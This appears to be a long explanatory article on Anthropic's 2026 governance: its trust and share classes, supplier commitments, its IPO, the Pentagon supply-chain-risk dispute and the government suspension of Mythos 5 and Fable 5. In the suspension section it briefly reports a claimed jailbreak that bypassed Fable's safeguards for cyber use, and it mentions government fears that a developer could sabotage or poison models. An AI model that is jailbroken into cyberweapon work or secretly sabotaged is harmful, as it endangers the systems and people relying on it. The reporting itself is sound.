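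The rules for changing the trust have been revised at least twice. According to Longterm Wiki, a partly automated reference site, an earlier charter allowed holders of 85% of the voting power to change the trust from November 2025, while a second route required the consent of 75% of the founders' own voting stock. An academic paper comparing the trust with OpenAI's nonprofit found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, according to Fortune (2026), which called this a "kill switch".

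By October 2026 the charter no longer contained an override. loops found that converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. loops concluded that any override must be in the agreement that governs the trust, which Anthropic had not published.

The listing brought a third arrangement. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees agree. The employees' Class E shares give them a vote on a few protected matters, and nobody can collect half of the general votes without the founders' share. An outside investor who wanted to abolish the trust to raise profits could once hope to buy enough stock, but would now have to persuade the founders.

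If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei over the other founders' objections, the founders and staff could, on Mowshowitz's reading, reverse the decision by voting. OpenAI's staff reversed a similar decision in 2023 by threatening to resign. Such an override has some merit because the trustees choose their own successors, and without it nobody could correct them if they went wrong. But it also means that the trust can probably prevail over the founders only if they have already lost the support of their staff.

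### How strong the trust is

Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything they disliked. Outsiders could not check its independence because the details were secret. In October 2026 the agreement governing the trust was still unpublished, as was a separate voting agreement to which the trust appears to be a party. The voting agreement might restrict whom the trust appoints, as loops pointed out.

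The founders also helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said this could either preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. He called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

The four trustees in office at the listing had distinguished careers, mostly outside AI. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke once chaired the US Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That seems right, and it matters if the hardest decisions turn out to be technical ones about whether a model is safe.

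Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it created the trust to ensure its directors had the right incentives at "key junctures", when its decisions would affect people far beyond the company. Ordinary directors answer to people who want the share price to rise, whereas the trustees have no stake in the price and neither the founders nor the shareholders can vote them out. Popular AI (2026) observes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the registration statement expressly denies the trustees any authority over strategy or daily management. Anthropic defends this limit on the grounds that part-time trustees would run an AI developer badly.

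The trust also gets advance notice of certain actions, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares, so its directors would have time to block them. If someone with no commitment to the mission, such as a government that seized it, obtained the Class T share, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

The trust's known influence so far has come mostly through appointing directors. Its appointees include Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and the lead independent director. Two other appointees, Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Trump's White House, make up the board's committee on safety and risk. The committee's powers in a crisis are less certain. Frazier saw no explicit requirement in the prospectus for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model. OpenAI's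 safety committee has a written power to halt a release, although that power is also untested.

The trust's majority has two qualifications. One of its four seats is subject to an additional approval requirement, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), and without that seat the trust would have only three of the seven directors. The trustees must also tell the board's nominating committee about any new trustee in advance. The committee has no veto, but Daniela Amodei sits on it, so the founders will hear about a trustee they dislike before the appointment. Stock exchange rules would normally keep an executive off the committee, but Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company".

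The critics' first objection is now much weaker, because outside investors can no longer remove the trust by themselves. The complaint about secrecy is still valid. The trustees have not yet fought publicly with the founders, so nobody knows which side the employees would take.

### What Amazon and Google have without votes

Amazon and Google had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic long before it went public. Nolan (2026), in *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic*, noted in June that the exact size of their stakes was not public. According to the final prospectus, the version of the filing that goes to buyers, Amazon owns 14.6% of the outstanding stock and Google owns 13.4%. At the listing price, those stakes were worth about $160 billion and $147 billion. Together the two companies own 28% of Anthropic, but they have no say in electing its directors because their shares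 are Class N.

The two cloud companies have a different kind of power as suppliers. They rent computers to Anthropic, design chips it uses, and sell its models to their own cloud customers. They also compete with it, Google most directly. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* lists the largest supply commitments from the final prospectus.

| Supplier | What Anthropic has committed to spend | Period | Supplier's own models |
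|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Gemini |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Grok |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Nova |
| Microsoft | $47.2 billion to $49.2 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | MAI |

The SpaceX contracts are the most surprising. Elon Musk, who failed to get control of OpenAI, controls SpaceX, which rents computers to Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor, while training Grok on others. These contracts are also the shortest. If Anthropic uses the full amount over about three years, it will pay SpaceX around $40 billion a year, compared with $11 billion a year for Amazon's contract and about $17 billion for Google's, if each is spread evenly.

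Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $417 billion to about $900 billion because they cover different sets of contracts. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported the $417 billion when the company first filed, counting only the minimum payments under agreements that Anthropic signed or amended between 1 January and 1 June 2026. Mowshowitz put the compute commitments in the same filing at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic signed or amended another $105.7 billion of agreements after 30 September, which accounts for nearly all of the rise to $900.9 billion in the final prospectus. Almost all of it is for compute and infrastructure.

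Only $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months from the end of September, and Anthropic can afford that. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, before the listing. Paying the rest depends on growth, because the $900.9 billion total is eleven times the company's annualized revenue in October, which was about $81 billion. But revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, so a forecast based on today's revenue would probably be too pessimistic.

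### What a supplier could withhold

A supplier is unlikely to switch off computers that Anthropic is renting. Doing so would break a contract worth tens of billions of dollars, and Amazon and Google would also reduce the value of their own shares in Anthropic. If a supplier did it anyway, Anthropic could sue and win, but damages paid years later would not undo the delay to a model.

A supplier could more realistically put pressure on Anthropic by limiting new capacity. It doesn't have to renew an expiring contract, and SpaceX's contracts end first. Nor does it have to offer Anthropic its best chips before its own researchers get them. By Epoch AI's estimates, Google DeepMind was using about a third more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Google supplied much of the compute for both. When chips are short, Google's executives have to decide how many go to Gemini and how many they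 rent to Anthropic, a competitor. That ordinary business decision could slow Anthropic down without anyone threatening it.

Some suppliers can also withhold money. Google agreed to provide another $20 billion of financing, subject to conditions, and $10 billion of that remains. The chipmaker AMD promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock as the company received and installed AMD's chips, and has so far paid half. Broadcom supplies computing equipment and offers loans to help Anthropic pay the rent on it. These contracts also govern what happens if Anthropic misses a payment. Zinner adds that the existence of such rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic, and there is no public evidence that one has.

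Having several suppliers protects Anthropic. None of the four in the table accounts for more than 14% of the total commitments, and each would like to take business from the others. But switching is slow, because Google's, Amazon's and Nvidia's chips need different software, and a data center with a gigawatt to spare is hard to find at short notice. Anthropic could probably survive a quarrel with any one of these companies, but it would have trouble if two of them refused it new capacity in the same year.

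Google and Amazon also depend on Anthropic. They built data centers expecting Anthropic to fill them, and both report gains when its value rises. Owing a supplier more than $100 billion gives Anthropic some bargaining power. SpaceX has less reason for restraint than Google or Amazon, because it did not buy stock at the listing and could use the same machines for Grok.

### The November listing

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November 2026, above its announced range of $70 to $78. According to Anthropic (2026), the offering consisted of 980 million shares, and the banks had an option to buy 147 million more. Trading opened at $111.50 on 19 November, and the shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November.

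The banks used their option in full. According to Anthropic (2026), the public offering totalled $93.5 billion when it closed. About $2 billion of that went to the seven founders, who sold some of their own shares. On the same day, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the investment arm of the chipmaker TSMC bought $26 billion of Class N stock at the same price. Together, the offering and the Class N sale came to $119.5 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees. Google and AMD supplied $12.5 billion of the total, which counted towards financing they had already promised.

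*Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion, second only to SpaceX among new listings. That figure includes options and stock that Anthropic has promised to employees but not yet issued. The issued shares were worth about $1.1 trillion.

People who bought Class A shares have one vote each and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote. They cannot choose a director, replace the chief executive, force a sale or make a public benefit corporation put profit first. Their votes could decide a question only if the founders failed to agree, because the Class F votes would then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

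Public shareholders have some rights that don't depend on winning a vote. They receive audited accounts every year, and they can sue if the company misleads them. Delaware law also lets holders of $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation go to court if they think the directors have failed to balance profit and purpose properly. They can't demand maximum profit under that law, but they can use it to argue that Anthropic is neglecting its mission.

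Public shareholders can also refuse to buy more shares. The $117 billion from the listing covers less than a seventh of what Anthropic has agreed to spend, so unless its revenue grows very quickly, it will have to raise money from investors again. The founders can ignore how the public votes, but if the share price has collapsed by then, they will have to sell more of the company to raise the same amount, or borrow from the suppliers.

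## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a dispute over military use

Anthropic's contract with the US military was tiny compared with its commitments to its suppliers. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, agreed to pay the company up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into military work. Seven months later the two sides clashed over two restrictions in the terms of use, and the government tried to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and defense contractor.

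Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, and most of the facts it sets out are undisputed. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Claude Gov, the version for national security users, had looser rules than the public one. Agencies could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but the terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision.

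In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous lethal weapons and on surveillance. Amodei thought Claude was too unreliable to operate lethal weapons on its own. He also argued that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged drafts by email from December until early March.

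On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, made the Pentagon's position a general rule by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. The order appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". After that, an exception for Anthropic would have given other suppliers a reason to ask for their own.

### The deadline

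Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would shut it out of government work and designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

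Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and called the people at Anthropic "Leftwing nut jobs". Just over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

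OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but the two sides never signed the new terms. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its departments to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days.

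### From lost contracts to the Defense Production Act

Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon, like any customer, could stop buying from it, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The other measures went much further than ending purchases.

Hegseth's order to contractors was potentially the most dangerous of them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the military, so the order, read literally, would have required them to stop renting computers to Anthropic. The government later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth this power. Its lawyers also told the court that contractors could use Claude for any work outside the Pentagon, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A contractor could even use Claude under a general license to write software for a national security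 system. The designation was much narrower than the post that announced it, but contractors had to decide what to do before they knew that. Several law firms suggested clients reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

Trump's order reached agencies outside defense. The Treasury, the government's personnel office and the housing finance regulator dropped Claude within days. State Department staff received an internal message "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP".

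The Defense Production Act would have had the opposite effect, forcing Anthropic to keep supplying the military. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require a company to accept contracts for national defense and fill them before other orders. A company that willfully refuses commits a crime. The president can also use the act to allocate scarce materials, pay for new production and collect information from industry. The first Trump administration used it to order ventilators during the Covid-19 pandemic, and in 2023 President Biden used it to make AI developers report on their largest training runs.

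It is unclear whether the act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. The act clearly lets the government tell a company to serve the military first. But the Pentagon already had Claude and was asking for different terms. Regulations under the act generally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Claude also refuses some requests because of how Anthropic trained it. If the Pentagon wanted a model without those refusals, Anthropic might have had to train a new one, and it could have argued that the act doesn't compel a company to invent a product. No court has had to decide this, because Hegseth chose the designation instead.

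The threat still hurt the government later, because Lin pointed out that the act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than as a danger to it. An army can need a product and distrust its maker, so the two positions aren't strictly contradictory. But the government said it feared that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its models, and forcing a suspected saboteur to supply more of them would be an odd response.

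### Why there were two lawsuits

Hegseth had made two designations, each under a different law. The older law, from 2010, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. Congress was worried about malicious code and counterfeit parts. The newer law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, so the government could argue that it needn't show the supplier is an adversary. It also lets an agency shorten the usual procedure when there is an urgent national security need.

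Challenges under the two laws also go to different courts. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under the 2018 act in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. The 2010 law has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged that designation in a federal trial court in San Francisco, where it could also challenge Trump's and Hegseth's orders. It filed both cases on 9 March.

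| | San Francisco case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court (Judge Lin) | D.C. Circuit (three judges) |
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Other measures challenged | Trump's order to agencies and Hegseth's order to contractors | None |
| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the measures temporarily | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
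| Main ruling | 27 August: mostly for Anthropic | 25 September: for the government, 2-1 |

### The San Francisco rulings

Lin's March order was a preliminary injunction, which a judge grants to prevent harm while a case continues if the plaintiff seems likely to win. The order returned everyone to their position before 27 February. The Pentagon did not have to use Anthropic's products and could still lawfully replace Claude. China Daily's *Court rebuffs Anthropic in AI battle with Pentagon* (2026) reported that the administration removed the labels and cleared government employees and contractors to keep using Claude. The government appealed, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

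In its August judgment, the court ruled on the merits. Its main finding was that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still have defeated the claim by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

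Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The Pentagon's whole written case for the designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael wrote in the memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of the company.

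Michael's technical argument, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation, also did badly. Anthropic replied that it cannot change or shut down a model after delivering it to the Pentagon, and cannot see what the military asks it. The Pentagon also tests each new version before using it. The government did not rebut any of this. Its lawyers argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so their remaining argument was that the Pentagon did not trust the company.

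Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process by giving it no notice and no chance to correct Michael's mistake about the technology. She thought the 2010 law was about covert sabotage and could not apply to a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. She found that Hegseth had broken the law's procedures, because he had not explained why milder measures would fail and had relied on a risk assessment by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time. Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

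Anthropic won only some of its claims. Lin rejected its argument that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers and dismissed claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the order. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The Washington rulings

The D.C. Circuit had a narrower case, about whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), three judges declined on 8 April to suspend the designation while they considered the case, but did not decide whether the designation was lawful. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer losses it could not recover. They weighed this "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect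 of judges managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict". They agreed to hear the case quickly.

The judges were already divided at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and that Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both are Trump appointees. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, appointed by the first President Bush, was sharply critical of Hegseth's decision. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the Pentagon then reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it on 3 June, so Anthropic filed a second petition to protect its position. The court combined the two petitions.

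On 25 September the D.C. Circuit rejected both by two votes to one, in an opinion that Katsas wrote and Rao joined. According to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users wanted, and the company and the Pentagon had argued over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in an operation abroad. The majority thought this was "ample support" for finding a national security risk. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail.

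On free speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. Henderson dissented.

Some of the disagreement with Lin comes from the different laws and measures. A contract dispute more plausibly explains why the Pentagon stopped using Claude than why the housing finance regulator did. But the two courts also drew opposite conclusions about motive from the same few days in February. The timing fits either theory, because Amodei refused the contract term and made his public criticism in the same statement. Michael's memo seems to me the better evidence, and it supports Lin because it lists Anthropic's behavior in the press as a reason for the designation. But it also lists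 the contract terms, so a court that defers to the military can find enough in it to uphold the decision.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's objection that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation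 Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November.

### Who should set the limits?

The Pentagon's best argument is that a military should not depend on a supplier that can veto lawful operations. Congress and the courts decide what the armed forces may do, and voters can replace the people who command them, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is not elected. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, made this argument to the D.C. Circuit. The institute added that a supplier that can withhold critical technology, alter it, or attach conditions to it creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

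For example, Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had offered to allow exceptions to their restrictions, but that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request each one. A commander under missile attack can't wait for the company to answer. Michael also complained that someone at Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company didn't object to that use, but an officer planning the next operation might still wonder whether Anthropic would object to that one.

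Anthropic could reply that it had no veto over anyone who bought a different model. The Pentagon had other suppliers, and Amodei had offered to help it switch. The government answered that Claude could still reach military systems through subcontractors, so it wasn't enough to stop buying directly. This worry is reasonable, but Michael didn't mention it in his memo, and Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already seem to deal with risky subcontractors.

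The objection that a private company is making public policy is stronger against Anthropic's surveillance restriction than against its weapons restriction. If a manufacturer says its product isn't reliable enough to fire weapons by itself, the buyer has good reason to listen, because the manufacturer has tested it. The surveillance restriction depends much more on a political judgment that some surveillance should be off limits even though Congress hasn't banned it. Many Americans would agree with Amodei about that.

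The central argument on Anthropic's side is that a government may choose its suppliers but may not punish a company for its views. One can support companies' right to speak without agreeing with Amodei about weapons. If officials can call a supplier a security risk because its public criticism makes them distrust it, every company with federal contracts has a reason to keep quiet. At a hearing in July, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unlawful to cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer would not answer yes or no.

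CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors uncertain. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs supporting Anthropic in Washington. AFPI filed the only brief supporting the government.

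The Pentagon is entitled to refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic is entitled to say publicly why it won't change them. The government's case is weakest on the boycott by contractors, which its own lawyers did not defend as lawful, and on the ban covering agencies with no military role. The exclusion from military systems is easier to justify, though the Pentagon could probably have achieved most of it by canceling contracts and writing new terms for subcontractors, without labeling an American company a security risk.

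### What it cost Anthropic, and what competitors accepted

The contract's full value was only about 0.6% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, and the company was much more worried about its other customers. More than 100 businesses contacted it to express doubts after the February orders, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it 50% to 100% of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026.

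Anthropic also made gains. Amodei told staff that the public saw the company "as the heroes" and that Claude had reached second place in the app store. The D.C. Circuit cited this in April as a sign that refusing the Pentagon had brought Anthropic some benefit. The November listing also went well, although the Washington designation was still in force.

That doesn't prove the threat was empty. Lin's injunction blocked the widest measures within a month, so nobody found out what would have happened if Amazon and Google had been forced to choose between Anthropic and the military. The narrower designation also affects companies it doesn't legally bind. After the September ruling, *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, an article by lawyers in Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor with a large Pentagon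 contract and a small Claude subscription may well decide that keeping Claude isn't worth the trouble.

OpenAI's deal made it easier for the Pentagon to do without Anthropic. Hegseth's January order applies to every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably had to accept "any lawful use" too. The agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer". In a memo to his staff, Amodei called this "safety theater" and called much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about it "just straight up lies". He wasn't a neutral observer, since OpenAI had just taken his customer. But if the contract permits every lawful use, technical safeguards would limit the military only where OpenAI let its model refuse a lawful request, which is the problem the Pentagon said it had with Claude.

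The Pentagon's leverage came largely from having another supplier ready, and it was weaker when Anthropic had something that others lacked. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. Ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. News outlets reported around that time that the National Security Agency had begun to deploy Mythos. The agency is part of the Department of Defense, which had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk the month before.

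## The White House and the release of new models

In April 2026, Anthropic still decided who could use Mythos. It gave about 50 organizations access through a program called Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their software. OpenAI ran a similar program, Daybreak, for its cybersecurity model. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that by July, government officials were choosing who got the newest models.

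Anthropic kept Mythos from the public because it could find flaws in major operating systems and exploit them without human help. Attackers and defenders both want that ability, but an attacker can use a flaw as soon as the model finds it, while a software company has to write a patch, test it and persuade its customers to install it. If defenders get the model a few weeks early, they can repair some of the worst flaws before criminals or foreign spies have an equally capable tool.

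The White House soon wanted a say in who got this head start. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to add another 70 organizations to Glasswing, citing national security. It also doubted that Anthropic had enough compute to serve both them and the government. In early May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described this as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first to beat China.

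### A voluntary review

In May, Trump was due to sign an executive order on the subject in front of technology executives in the Oval Office. The White House canceled the ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version that cut the government's review period from 90 days to 30, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

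The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs several agencies to design a review with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber abilities to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, and they get the model before the public does. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, although press accounts often described the 30 days as the wait before public release.

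Taking part in the review is voluntary. Nothing in the review provisions authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But that wording did not limit the government's other powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

In an essay published on 10 June, Amodei called for mandatory testing of frontier models by qualified outsiders. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and AI that speeds up research on any of these dangers, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block a dangerous model, with protection against political favoritism.

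On 12 June, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received the letter that barred foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the safer version of Mythos that it had released to the public days earlier. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it had to cut off Americans too.

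The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the reason. According to Sacks, a "highly credible trusted partner" of both had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that made the model usable as a cyberweapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when it refused. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Amazon may simply have reported a security problem, as a good customer should. As a large shareholder, it also had money to lose if Anthropic suffered.

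Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The model found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Before the launch, testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The American and British governments had also reviewed the model before its release, according to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank.

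Independent experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said almost nobody in cybersecurity thought the action had a factual basis. The government may have had evidence it couldn't publish, but its letter did not specify the concern even to Anthropic, the only company that could fix the model.

### Is using a model an export?

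The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company privately that it needs a license for certain exports, effective immediately. The department had used such notices to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein found no earlier case of the government using export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

The department cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One was a regulation on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, although the ban also covered Canadians and Germans. The other was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that a foreigner who types a question into Fable has received an export.

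American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Handing over model weights would probably count. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights or the source code. The Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service that these rules don't cover, and in 2016 it also said that potential access to technology was not in itself a release.

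The government's best reply is that a foreign company can learn a lot from a model's answers through distillation, which means training its own model on them to acquire some of the original model's abilities. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The Harvard essay responds that engineers can also laboriously reconstruct an ordinary program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States doesn't cover that version. Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that some individual answers could be controlled technology if they helped somebody build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking those answers, but the letter covered both models entirely.

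Rozenshtein considers the government's authority plausible but untested. In January, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it thought existing law had a gap. A legal technology company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, which made a ruling much less urgent.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

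OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6 on 26 June. That day Altman announced what he called "bad news", that the company was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. About 20 customers could use the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, described them as customers the administration had approved. OpenAI described them more mildly, as partners whose participation it had "shared with the government". The company also objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default".

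Hours later, Anthropic announced that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for a group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, reportedly more than 100 organizations. Fable, the version with stronger safeguards, stayed offline. It was strange for customers to see the more dangerous model return first, though there was some logic in this, because a company can vet 100 organizations but not the public.

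| Model | Government action | Who had access in the meantime | End of the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Directive on 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic | 30 June |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Directive on 12 June | Nobody outside Anthropic until 26 June, then approved organizations | 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Request before the launch on 26 June | About 20 customers | 9 July |

Anthropic's public model was under export controls for 18 days, and OpenAI's general launch came 13 days late. The difference is small, but Anthropic had to withdraw a product that people were already using, while OpenAI only had to postpone one. Any developer comparing the two cases would probably prefer to cooperate. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Google gave the government its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release in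 July.

CNBC's two sources said officials were now dictating which companies could use the newest models, and one said future lists of partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this, saying that the administration doesn't approve releases and that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Yet on 8 July Axios had reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

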